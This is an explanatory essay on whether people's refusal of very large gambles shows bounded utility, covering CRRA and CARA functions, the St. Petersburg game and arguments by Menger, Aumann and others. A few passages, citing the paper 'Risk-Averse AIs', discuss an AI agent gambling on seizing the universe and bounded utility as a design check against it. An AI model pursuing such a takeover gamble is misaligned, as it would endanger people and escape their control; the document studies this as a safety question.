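# Risk Aversion over Very Large Stakes as Evidence for Bounded Utility

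## Risk aversion and bounded utility: the basic ideas

Suppose a person can have either $1 million for certain or a fair coin flip that pays $50 million on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $25 million on average, but many people would still take the million. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Someone who turns down this flip is more averse to risk than that definition requires, because the gamble's average payoff is twenty-five times the sure amount. On one common reading, the refusal shows that extra money matters less to people the more they have, so that the fiftieth million is worth much less to them than the first. A stronger reading is that there is a limit to how much the person can value any outcome, however large the prize. Decision theorists then say that the person's utility is bounded. The difference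 matters beyond personal finance, because an agent with bounded utility might have little reason to risk a safe and comfortable existence for a chance of something astronomically larger.

The choice is a familiar one online. Wallet Hacks, a personal finance blog, discussed a version from Twitter with a red button for the sure million and a green one for an even chance of $50 million, and complained that the word "mathematics" in the question pushed readers towards green. In July 2026 YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they would rather receive $50,000 instantly or flip a coin for a 50% chance to win $1 million. It had asked Britons the same question in pounds five days earlier. Most people in both countries took the sure money, even though the average value of the flip was ten times as large, according to Straight Arrow's news report *The viral ‘$50k or coin-flip for $1M’ question is less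 about math*, which gives the samples as 15,887 Americans and 4,598 Britons. Americans were slightly more willing to flip.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much an agent values it. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: EU = Σ p(x)·u(x). Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by expected utility and picks the highest.

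The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, considers a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function must therefore represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

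*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, defines differences in utility only in terms of preferences between gambles. Saying that the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001 means that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It implies nothing about how hard the agent would work for the extra dollar or how much it would enjoy having it.

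Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to measure pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typically take it to measure preference, including preference between gambles. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes a further disagreement. Some think utilities measure something real, such as strength of desire, while others think they are only a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. On either view, "human utility is bounded" is a different claim from "human happiness has a maximum". A person's happiness could have a limit even if they would accept ever longer odds for ever larger benefits to their grandchildren.

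The utility scale also has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperatures. The height of a ceiling on utility is therefore arbitrary, and the same preferences can be represented with a ceiling of 0, 1 or 500. But whether a ceiling exists is not arbitrary, because rescaling cannot create or remove one.

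### Certainty equivalent and risk premium

Suppose an agent with no money, whose utility is the square root of its wealth in dollars, is offered an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of $100 is 10 and that of $0 is 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so the agent is indifferent between the two, and $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

The gamble pays $50 on average, and the difference between that average and the certainty equivalent, here also $25, is the risk premium. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most income the agent would give up to be free of the risk, and credits the idea to a 1964 paper by John Pratt. The abstract of *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt 2013), a reprint of that paper, also uses the name "insurance premium". The name fits because a householder who pays more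 for fire cover than the average loss from fire is paying a risk premium.

An agent whose utility is linear in money would value the same gamble at $50, its expected value. Its risk premium is zero, and economists call it risk-neutral. The square-root agent would take any certain amount above $25 over the even chance of $100. It would therefore take a certain $40, which is the choice *Risk-Averse AIs* uses to illustrate risk aversion.

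The outcomes in all such calculations are, strictly speaking, levels of total wealth, not gains. This matters little for an agent who starts with nothing, but a great deal for anyone else, because the same coin flip can look reckless to a person with $10,000 and attractive to a person with $10 million.

### Concave and bounded

The square root is an example of a concave function, in which each further unit adds no more than the one before. Lecture slides from Columbia University show how concavity produces risk aversion. A pauper holds a ticket with an even chance of paying $1 million or nothing, and a rich person offers to buy it for $499,999. Suppose the pauper's utility is 0 for $0, 10 for $499,999, and 16 for $1 million. Roughly, the first half-million is worth 10 and the second only 6. Keeping the ticket has an expected utility of 8 and selling it has a utility of 10, so the pauper should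 sell, even though the price is a dollar below the ticket's average value.

Within expected utility theory the connection runs both ways. Concave utility never makes an agent prefer a gamble to its average payoff, and the economist Matthew Rabin, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, calls concavity the only explanation of risk aversion that the theory allows. (Whether the theory is right to allow only one is a matter of long dispute.)

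A utility function is bounded above if there is a finite number it never exceeds, however good the outcome. A concave function need not be bounded above, because it can keep flattening forever and still grow past every finite number. The two properties are easy to confuse because both suggest a curve that flattens out.

The natural logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed as a utility function for money in the eighteenth century, grows more and more slowly but has no upper bound. Under logarithmic utility, $1 million has a utility of about 13.8, $50 million about 17.7 and $1 trillion about 27.6. Every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same 2.3 units, so a large enough sum can reach any finite level of utility, although no sum has infinite utility.

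The utility function −1/w, where w is wealth, rises with every dollar but never reaches zero. Its value is −1 at $1, −0.1 at $10, and −0.000001 at $1 million. Doubling wealth from any starting point gains half of all the utility that remains to be gained. An agent with this function and $10,000 would therefore prefer a certain second $10,000 to a coin flip that would bring it a fortune of any size on heads and leave it with its present $10,000 on tails. An agent with logarithmic utility and the same wealth would accept the flip if the prize were large enough.

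### Two standard families

Economists mostly work with two families of concave functions, which differ in what they hold constant as the agent gets richer.

The first is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, falls as wealth rises in proportion. Formally γ = −w·u″(w)/u′(w), which is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility drops when wealth goes up by one per cent. A CRRA agent has the same γ at every level of wealth, and its utility function is

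u(w) = (w^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) for γ ≠ 1, and u(w) = ln w for γ = 1.

With γ = 0, this is a straight line. With γ = 2, it becomes 1 − 1/w, which is the function from the last few paragraphs shifted up by one.

CRRA utility is bounded above only when γ exceeds 1. When wealth doubles, marginal utility falls by a factor of 2^γ. Each doubling contains twice as many dollars as the one before, but each dollar adds only 1/2^γ as much utility, so the doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility in total. If γ is 1, every doubling adds the same amount, and utility grows without limit. If γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, and a sum like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. In general, the upper bound is 1/(γ − 1). When γ is 1 or more, utility also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

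The second family is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α greater than zero.

This function is always bounded above by 1. The coefficient α sets how quickly utility approaches that bound as wealth grows. Each additional ln 2/α dollars (about 0.69/α) halves the remaining distance, whatever the agent's starting wealth, so the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which recommends CARA as a design target for AI systems, gives the example of an agent with α = 0.000001. At any level of wealth, this agent is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is very nearly risk-neutral over sums of that size, but it is extremely cautious over hundreds of millions of dollars.

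The table compares four utility functions. Each agent starts with $10,000, and the last two columns give the certainty equivalent of a coin flip that pays the stated prize on heads and nothing on tails.

| Utility function | Formula | Bounded above? | Flip for $50 million | Flip for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | w | No | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | ln w | No | about $697,000 | about $7.1 million |
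| CRRA, γ = 2 | 1 − 1/w | Yes, at 1 | about $9,996 | just under $10,000 |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | 1 − e^(−0.000001w) | Yes, at 1 | about $693,000 | about $693,000 |

The logarithmic agent and the CARA agent value the flip for $50 million almost equally, and both would take the sure million instead. If the prize were a hundred times larger, the logarithmic agent would choose the flip over the million, but the CARA agent's valuation would change by less than a dollar, because it was already practically at its maximum with the $50 million prize.

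### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument under examination is short.

1. People refuse gambles that offer a small or even chance of an enormous prize in place of a good sure thing.
2. They refuse because their utility is bounded above.
3. So agents with human values would not stake their safety on a chance of cosmic resources.

"Cosmic resources" means the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, which are worth vastly more than $50 million. "Agents with human values" covers human-derived agents, which could be a person's brain emulated on a computer, the successors of present-day humans, or an AI system trained on human choices and text. *Risk-Averse AIs* shows why the last step matters. A risk-neutral agent that gives itself a 50% chance of seizing the universe would give up the attempt only if offered more than half the universe. An agent with bounded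 utility might accept a modest, reliable income instead. The same paper suggests that risk aversion over resources plausibly explains much of why humans so rarely try to take over the world.

Each step can fail without the others. People might not refuse these gambles as reliably as the first step requires. Someone who turns down a flip for $50 million might accept one for $50 billion, and people answering a poll have no money at stake. Or people might refuse every such gamble for some reason other than a ceiling on utility. Uri Gneezy, an economist at the University of California San Diego, told Straight Arrow that no economic model clearly explains the answers to the $50,000 question. He said the closest is regret theory, on which people take the sure money because they expect to regret losing the flip.

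The third step requires more than a bound on the utility people get from personal gains. Utility could be bounded in dollars but unbounded in lives saved or centuries lived, and a human-derived agent might not inherit the bound. Even an agent with bounded utility would take the cosmic gamble if the odds were good enough or its present position were bad enough. The conclusion might also be true even if the second step is false, since an agent with unbounded utility could refuse the gamble because it had inherited a human dread of regret.

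## What refusing a gamble can and cannot show about an upper limit

The argument's second step goes from a refusal to a ceiling on utility, and expected utility theory gives an exact condition for when that inference is valid. Take an agent with wealth w who must choose between a sure gain s and a gamble that adds X with probability p and otherwise adds nothing. The agent prefers the sure gain when

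u(w + s) > p·u(w + X) + (1 − p)·u(w).

Subtracting u(w) from both sides gives

u(w + s) − u(w) > p·[u(w + X) − u(w)].

The left side is the utility that the sure gain adds. The right side is the utility that the prize would add, multiplied by p, the chance of getting it. A refusal therefore means that the prize adds less than 1/p times as much utility as the sure gain. If an expected utility maximiser turns down an even chance of $50 million for a sure $1 million, the $50 million adds less than twice as much utility as the first million, so the other $49 million together add less than the first million.

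### Refusing every prize

Suppose now that the agent would refuse the gamble whatever the prize. The inequality then holds for every X, and rearranging it gives

u(w + X) < u(w) + [u(w + s) − u(w)]/p for every X.

The right side is finite and does not depend on X, so it is an upper limit on utility. One sure gain and one probability are enough to show this, provided the person would refuse the gamble for every prize X.

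If utility has no upper limit, then for any sure gain and any chance of winning, however small, some prize is large enough that the agent will take the gamble. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, imagines a choice between $100 million for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of a blank cheque. An agent with unbounded utility prefers the chance of the cheque, because it could always write in a sum large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Levy expects that very few people would do the same. Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small*, prove a related result for a wider class of theories, including some in which people weight probabilities. In these theories, if utility is unbounded, some schedule of prizes is preferred to any sure sum.

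So refusing every prize implies a ceiling. The converse is weaker. Let U be the lowest ceiling on a utility function that always rises but never reaches it. The agent refuses every prize exactly when

[u(w + s) − u(w)] / [U − u(w)] ≥ p.

The denominator is all the utility the agent could still gain, and the fraction is the share of it that the sure gain supplies. An agent with bounded utility refuses the gamble, however large the prize, if that share is at least as large as the chance of winning. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example u(x) = 1 − a^x, with a about 0.618. Each extra dollar supplies about 38% of the remaining utility, so this agent prefers a sure $1 to a one-in-four chance of any prize. At even odds, it would accept the gamble if the prize were large enough.

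Cox and Sadiraj prove that if utility is bounded, then for any starting amount there is a finite sure gain that a person would prefer to a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large. With one version of the CARA function, for example, a person prefers a certain $32 to a coin flip between $22 and any sum. Cox and Sadiraj call this implausible risk aversion and count it against bounded utility. But the sure gain required can be far larger than anything a person is ever offered, as the next example shows.

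### A sure million for someone with $50,000

Suppose the agent has $50,000 and can choose between a sure $1 million and a coin flip for X. The sure million would multiply its wealth by 21.

For an agent with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a sure $1 million adds ln 21, or about 3.04, to utility. The agent prefers a coin flip for $X or nothing only if winning would add more than twice as much. Winning must therefore multiply the agent's wealth by more than 21², or 441, to over $22.05 million, which requires X to exceed $22 million.

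With γ = 2, utility is −1/w (plus a constant), and the sure million gives the agent 20/21 of all the utility it could still gain. The agent therefore refuses the gamble at even odds however large X is, and would do so at any chance of winning up to about 95%.

With γ = 1.1 the agent also has bounded utility, but its utility approaches the ceiling very slowly. A sure million closes only 26% of the gap between its current utility and the ceiling. Because this is less than the 50% chance of winning, the agent prefers the coin flip if the prize exceeds about $85 million. It would refuse the coin flip for every prize only if the sure gain multiplied its wealth by at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which requires a gain of about $51 million. No sure gain would make an agent with logarithmic utility refuse every prize.

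Among CRRA agents with $50,000, only those with γ above about 1.23 choose a guaranteed $1 million over every coin flip, however large the prize. Agents with γ between 1 and about 1.23 also have bounded utility, but they accept the flip if the prize is large enough. Accepting a flip for $85 million therefore does not show that a person's utility is unbounded.

### The effect of starting wealth

If the γ = 2 agent has $50 million, with the same utility function and ceiling, the sure million raises its wealth by only 2% and supplies only 1/51 of the utility it could still gain. The agent accepts the coin flip once X passes about $2.04 million, compared with $2 million for a risk-neutral agent. In general, a sure gain of s at wealth w supplies s/(w + s) of the utility this agent could still gain. It therefore refuses every coin flip against a sure million if it has $1 million or less, and accepts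 some if it has more.

| Utility function | Bounded above? | Smallest prize that wins, w = $50,000 | Smallest prize that wins, w = $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | No | $22 million | $2.02 million |
| CRRA, γ = 1.1 | Yes | about $85 million | $2.02 million |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | Yes | none | $2.04 million |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | Yes | none | none |

With $50 million in wealth, the three CRRA agents are almost indistinguishable, although one has no upper limit on its utility and another refused every prize when it was poorer. Refusals by people of modest means therefore don't predict refusals by the rich. The rich γ = 2 agent is still risk-averse, and would again refuse a coin flip for any prize if the sure gain were $50 million instead of $1 million. Its choice depends on the size of the sure gain relative to its wealth.

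The CARA agent behaves differently, because its attitude to a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. With α = 0.000001, a sure million always closes 63% of the gap between its current utility and the upper limit, so it takes the million over a coin flip for any sum. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives a more extreme example with α = 0.01, in which the agent prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of any sum, however wealthy it is. Predicting how a richer agent would choose therefore requires knowing how its utility curve approaches the limit, as well as that the limit exists.

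Levy considers the opposite extreme, very low wealth, with a choice between ending up with $1 for certain and an even chance of ending up with either one cent or all the wealth in the world, which Levy puts at roughly $1,000 trillion. A CRRA agent with γ above 1.15 takes the dollar. Levy thinks hardly anyone would, and concludes that γ must be below 1.15. But an agent with γ = 1.2 and $50,000 would give up a sure $1 million for an even chance of winning more than about $9.5 billion, which seems cautious but not absurd. The same γ gives an absurd result at one cent only if we assume it holds all the way down to destitution, where few people have settled preferences. Even if we accept Levy's conclusion, it doesn't settle whether utility has an upper limit. A second thought experiment gives a lower limit of 0.75 for γ, and the range from 0.75 to 1.15 includes both bounded and unbounded functions.

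There is some direct evidence that people become more willing to gamble as the amount they hold increases. Harrison and colleagues gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 choices each between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. One choice was between a sure $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25. Another was between a sure $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145, so the possible loss was still $8 and the possible gain $10. The estimated probability of choosing the sure amount was 68% at $15 and 33% at $135.

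The sums were tiny, and the subjects were all students at one university. It is also unclear what w should measure, because an extra $120 hardly changes most students' total wealth, and a shift this large suggests that they were considering the money in the experiment rather than everything they owned. If people answer questions about millions in the same way, their savings may matter less to their answers than the formal test implies.

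Polls are also limited because they usually record one answer per person, at whatever wealth that person has. Cox and Sadiraj consider a group of people with anything from $100 to $300,000, all of whom refuse the same small coin flip. Their refusals don't show that any one person would refuse at every level of wealth, because the theory allows different people to have different utility functions. Cox and Sadiraj show how to give each person a separate function that explains the refusal and still implies sensible choices over large sums. An experimenter has to vary the same person's wealth to learn how refusal changes with it.

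### Why no finite set of choices can settle the matter

The test for a ceiling requires refusal of every prize, and nobody can offer every prize. Suppose an experimenter has recorded any number of choices, and let M be the highest level of total wealth that any of the options could have produced. Suppose also that some increasing, concave utility function u explains all the choices. Let m be its slope at M, which is positive. Now keep u exactly as it is up to M and continue it beyond M in two ways:

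- Levelling off: u(M) + mM·(1 − M/x)
- Rising forever: u(M) + mM·ln(x/M)

Here x is total wealth above M. Both continuations start at u(M) with slope m and are increasing and concave. The first never exceeds u(M) + mM, while the second grows without limit. Every outcome in the experiment was at or below M, where the two functions are identical, so they assign the same expected utility to every option and predict the same choices. The data therefore provide no evidence for one over the other. More tests below M would not change this, and tests above M would only raise the point at which the functions separate.

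The two continuations can disagree widely beyond M. Suppose an agent has $50,000 and its utility is logarithmic up to $1 billion. Whichever way its utility continues, it prefers a coin flip for anything over $22 million to a sure $1 million. If the chance of winning is only 20%, it refuses the gamble for every prize within the tested range. With the rising continuation, it accepts once the prize passes about $204 billion. It never accepts with the levelling continuation, because the sure $1 million already provides 28% of all the utility it could still gain, which is more than a 20% chance of any prize can provide.

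Economists who study how to infer preferences from choices have found the same limit on what choices can show, using more general methods. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) proves that a concave utility function can explain a finite set of choices whenever those choices meet certain consistency conditions. The proof extends the function beyond the largest observed amount as a straight line with positive slope, so it rises without limit. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen, 2009) instead shows how to build bounded functions that match a CRRA function except at very small or very large amounts. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) points out that choices reveal a preference, at best, over the options tested, and that there is "no hope" of approximating the preference elsewhere if it behaves very differently there.

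An experimenter cannot get round this by testing ever larger prizes. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives conditions under which estimates converge on a person's true preference as the number of choices grows. Even under those conditions, no finite number of choices can reveal a ceiling, because a series of bounded functions, each levelling off later than the one before, can converge on an unbounded one.

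Tests that use money are also limited by how much wealth exists. An agent with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would give up a sure $1 million for a one-in-ten chance of a prize only if the prize were more than 800 times Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world. It would therefore refuse the gamble for any prize that anyone could actually pay, even though its utility has no upper limit. Levy suggests that most economists are untroubled by unbounded utility functions because the prizes that make them look paradoxical may be too large to mean anything.

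Estimates of γ can seem to avoid the problem. If a researcher fits a CRRA function to someone's choices and finds γ = 2, the fitted function has a ceiling. But the ceiling comes from the assumption that γ stays the same at sums nobody tested. As Suen shows, what matters is relative risk aversion at very large amounts. If it stays above 1 by some fixed margin, utility is bounded above, and if it stays at or below 1, utility is unbounded. (If it only sinks towards 1 from above, either can happen. The function ln(ln w) has relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/ln w, which is always more than 1 at large w, and yet it grows without limit.)

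There are also reasons to doubt that γ is constant. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, study utility functions with both an upper and a lower limit, and connect them with relative risk aversion that rises with wealth, as Arrow had proposed in 1965. Someone with such a utility function could show a γ below 1 over ordinary sums and still have an upper limit. Demuynck and Hjertstrand do not assume a constant γ, and compute the narrowest range of values that can explain each person's choices. When they gave more weight to fitting the choices than to narrowing the range, the ends of the range for 1,182 Dutch subjects averaged 0.28 and 1.45. These averages fall on either side of 1, the value that separates bounded from unbounded CRRA functions.

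### What the choices do establish

Within the tested range, choices put limits on ratios of utility. If someone refuses a gamble with probability p of winning a prize and takes a sure gain instead, the prize adds at most 1/p times as much utility as the sure gain. The limit is "at most" rather than "less than" because, as Chambers and colleagues point out, a person who chooses one option may like the other equally well. If the person accepts the gamble, the prize adds at least 1/p times as much. Most people in the YouGov polls preferred a sure 50,000 to an even chance of a million. If they were maximising expected utility and would choose the same way with real money, the remaining 950,000 adds no more utility for them than the first 50,000.

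An experimenter can learn more by holding the prize fixed and changing the odds until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount. At that break-even probability p, the ratio of utilities is exactly 1/p. Repeating this for larger and larger prizes traces the utility curve. The table gives the break-even probabilities for agents with $50,000 who could take a sure $1 million instead of the gamble.

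| Prize | Logarithmic | CRRA, γ = 1.1 | CRRA, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 57% | 64% | 96% |
| $100 million | 40% | 49% | 95% |
| $1 billion | 31% | 42% | 95% |
| $1 trillion | 18% | 32% | 95% |
| $1,000 trillion | 13% | 29% | 95% |
| Limit as the prize grows | 0% | 26% | 95% |

The γ = 2 agent is easy to recognise because its break-even probability hardly changes as the prize rises above $10 million. Anyone who answered this way would have shown that their utility is nearly flat from $10 million to the largest prize tested, which for most practical purposes is equivalent to an upper limit. The logarithmic and γ = 1.1 agents are much harder to tell apart. Their break-even probabilities differ by nine percentage points for a prize of $100 million, a gap that could easily be lost in the noise of hypothetical answers, and both probabilities are still falling at $1,000 trillion.

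If utility is concave, refusing a gamble also tells us about some gambles with larger prizes, because multiplying a prize by ten multiplies the utility it adds by at most ten. Someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $50 million must also prefer the same sure million to a 5% chance of $500 million, or a one-in-a-million chance of $25 trillion. The same holds for any larger prize at longer odds, as long as the average payoff is no more than $25 million. But the refusal doesn't show whether they would turn down an even chance of $500 million. An agent with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in wealth would refuse the even chance of $50 million but accept an even chance of anything above about $102 million.

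## The St. Petersburg gamble and the case for a ceiling on utility

No finite set of choices can reveal a ceiling on utility, so much of the case for one rests on a thought experiment about a gamble with infinitely many prizes. The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, using a die. His letters, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), show that another mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In Cramer's version, now called the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is one coin if heads comes up on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss.

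The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the average payoff is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The average payoff of the St. Petersburg gamble is infinite. Someone who valued gambles by their average payoff would give everything they owned for one play, yet Cramer and Bernoulli agreed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins.

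### Cramer's ceiling and Bernoulli's logarithm

Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. He supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, was worth no more to him than 2²⁴. In modern terms, he assumed a bounded utility function. The first 24 tosses then contribute half a coin each and all later ones together contribute one more, so the game is worth 13 coins. Cramer did not think this assumption quite right, because 100 million coins would please him more than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried valuing money by its square root, which has no upper limit, and found the game was then worth about 2.9 coins.

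Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the logarithmic solution in 1738, in a paper for the St. Petersburg academy translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He calculated that the game is worth 2 ducats to someone with nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, 4 to someone with 100 and 6 to someone with 1,000. All three functions give the game a small value, but only one has a ceiling, so the original game is evidence for concave utility at most.

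Nicolas accepted neither solution. He thought people refuse to pay 20 coins because they expect to lose them and treat a very small chance of a great sum as no chance at all. If any probability of 1/32 or less counts as zero, the game is worth 2 coins. Cramer replied that he had been looking for a reason why he himself should refuse, not guessing why other people do. This matters for the argument from refusals to bounded utility, because a ceiling on utility could be an excellent reason to refuse a gamble even if nobody refuses for that reason.

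### Menger's construction

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that even with logarithmic utility, the gamble's expected utility is infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose a player with wealth w wins w·e^(2ⁿ) − w if the first head comes on toss n. This prize multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2ⁿ), which adds 2ⁿ to its logarithm. The probability of winning it is 1/2ⁿ, so each toss contributes 1 to expected utility, and the total is infinite.

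For a player with $10,000, the first four prizes are about $64,000, $536,000, $29.8 million and $89 billion. The fifth is about 790 times Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world.

The same recipe works against any utility function with no upper limit. Cox and Sadiraj set it out in general form: because utility eventually passes every finite number, there is always some prize xₙ with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and so

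Σ (1/2ⁿ)·u(xₙ) ≥ 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This construction fails if the utility function is bounded, because no prize has enough utility for the later tosses. No gamble can have an expected utility above the ceiling.

Menger concluded that utility must be bounded. His reasoning can be laid out like this:

1. People rank gambles by expected utility, including gambles with infinitely many prizes.
2. If utility has no ceiling, some gamble has infinite expected utility.
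3. Anyone offered that gamble would therefore give up any sure sum to play it.
4. No normal person would do so.
5. So utility has a ceiling.

The existence of the gamble is a matter of mathematics, and the willingness to give up any sure sum for it follows from ranking gambles by expected utility. One can therefore resist the argument only by denying that people rank gambles by expected utility, as Nicolas Bernoulli in effect did, or by denying that normal people would refuse the trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that paying an enormous price for the original game seems absurd but leads to no formal contradiction.

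The claim about normal people also has to cover every schedule of prizes. Someone who refuses Menger's schedule cannot have utility that grows as fast as the logarithm. But ln(ln w) also grows without limit, and it gives Menger's gamble a finite value. The prizes would have to be roughly e^(e^(2ⁿ)) for the gamble to have infinite value under that function, and larger still under a function that grows more slowly.

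### Peters's objection

In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters disputes Menger's statement that "no normal person will risk a large amount or even his fortune" on the modified game. The worst result in that game, heads on the first toss, pays more than six times the player's wealth. Someone with $10,000 who spends all of it on a ticket would end up with at least $63,891. Many normal people might well buy a ticket on those terms. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Peters concludes that errors in Menger's paper invalidate its case against unbounded utility.

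Peters is right about the example, but it is easy to repair. Suppose the gamble pays nothing unless the first ten tosses all land tails, and follows Menger's schedule after that. This subtracts only ten units from an infinite sum, so expected utility is still infinite for a player who doesn't spend everything on the ticket. The ticket now loses 1,023 times in 1,024, but an agent with logarithmic utility would still pay any price short of its whole fortune for it.

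Peters also points out that if the list of prizes is finite, a logarithmic agent has a maximum price below its total wealth. That maximum can still be very close to the total. If the repaired gamble stops after the twentieth toss, an agent with $10,000 would pay all but about 45 cents. So the absurd purchases can occur with a finite list of prizes, though they do depend on prizes too large to mean anything as money. The last prize, in dollars, has more than 455,000 digits.

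Peters's own solution does without utility. He asks how fast a player's wealth would grow if the player faced the same lottery again and again. The long-run growth rate per round, for a ticket costing c in the original game, is

Σ (1/2ⁿ)·[ln(w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹) − ln w]

and the player should buy if it is positive. The formula is the same as the expected change in logarithmic utility, but here the logarithm comes from the way gains and losses compound, and implies nothing about how much anyone values money. If Peters is right, people could refuse the original game for a good reason that has nothing to do with a ceiling. As he says himself, though, the reasoning doesn't apply when the player cannot expect to meet equivalent gambles in future. A once-in-a-lifetime choice between $1 million and a coin flip for $50 million is hard to see as one of a series.

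### Savage, Arrow and Aumann

Some theorists arrive at bounded utility from general principles of rational choice. The statistician Leonard Savage derived utilities and probabilities together from an agent's preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Any such assignment counts as an act, so the agent must be able to rank acts with infinitely many different outcomes. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded.

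Unbounded utility conflicts with a standard continuity condition. In the version given in Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse. Let p be a gamble with infinite expected utility, q a sure million dollars, and r nothing. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing p also has infinite expected utility, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. Every mixture of p and r is therefore better than the million, and the condition fails. An agent that ranks all gambles by expected utility and satisfies continuity must have bounded utility. In his 1971 exposition of risk aversion, Kenneth Arrow assumed bounded utility to avoid gambles of this kind, as Cox and Sadiraj explain.

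This result is only as convincing as the requirement that agents rank every infinite gamble. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, describes a different construction that excludes the troublesome gambles from the start, using a rule that does not mention utility. Without those gambles, the axioms no longer imply that utility is bounded. Preferring Savage's axioms because they imply bounded utility is circular unless there is an independent reason to believe utility is bounded. However, the restriction leaves agents without guidance if they are offered one of the excluded gambles.

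The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an argument that does not use infinite gambles. He made it in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977), a reply to other economists' comments on the problem, and Lehmann summarises it. Suppose you are sure of a long and happy life. If utility has no ceiling, then for any probability, however small, some outcome is so good that you should give up that life for the chance of it, even if losing means something as bad as immediate death. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism, and some defend it, but Aumann found it very unreasonable.

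I think this is the best of the arguments for a ceiling.

It needs only two outcomes and doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay out money. It also avoids the guaranteed profit that spoiled Menger's example, because the gambler is nearly certain to lose everything. The gamble has the same form as the previous section's test for a ceiling. Here the sure gain is a good life, and the person refuses to risk it for any possible prize.

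Lehmann accepts the refusal but denies that it requires a finite ceiling. If a long and happy life itself has infinite utility, nothing is infinitely better than it, and no small chance of anything else can outweigh it. But someone who valued their life that way would reject any increase in the risk of losing it for a finite benefit, so they would never cross a road to save a dollar. Most people take such risks daily, which suggests that a ceiling is the more natural reading of Aumann's example, provided people rank gambles by expected utility at all.

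### Cox and Sadiraj's dilemma

Cox and Sadiraj agree that unbounded utility leads to St. Petersburg gambles, but argue that a ceiling only replaces this problem with the implausible refusals described in the previous section. One of their examples is a bounded function from the expo-power family, which combines the CRRA and CARA forms. With the parameters they choose, an agent prefers $77 for sure to an even chance of nothing or any sum, however large.

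The function u(x) = 1 − aˣ, with a about 0.618, shows how a mild preference can lead to an extreme one. Harrison and colleagues take it from a 1988 paper by Bengt Hansson. Someone with this utility function is indifferent between a certain extra $1 and an even chance of $3 or nothing, however much they already have. Giving up 50 cents of average payoff for certainty is cautious but not bizarre. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives a³ − 2a + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.618. Yet the same person, as the previous section described, prefers a sure $1 to a one-in-four chance of any sum.

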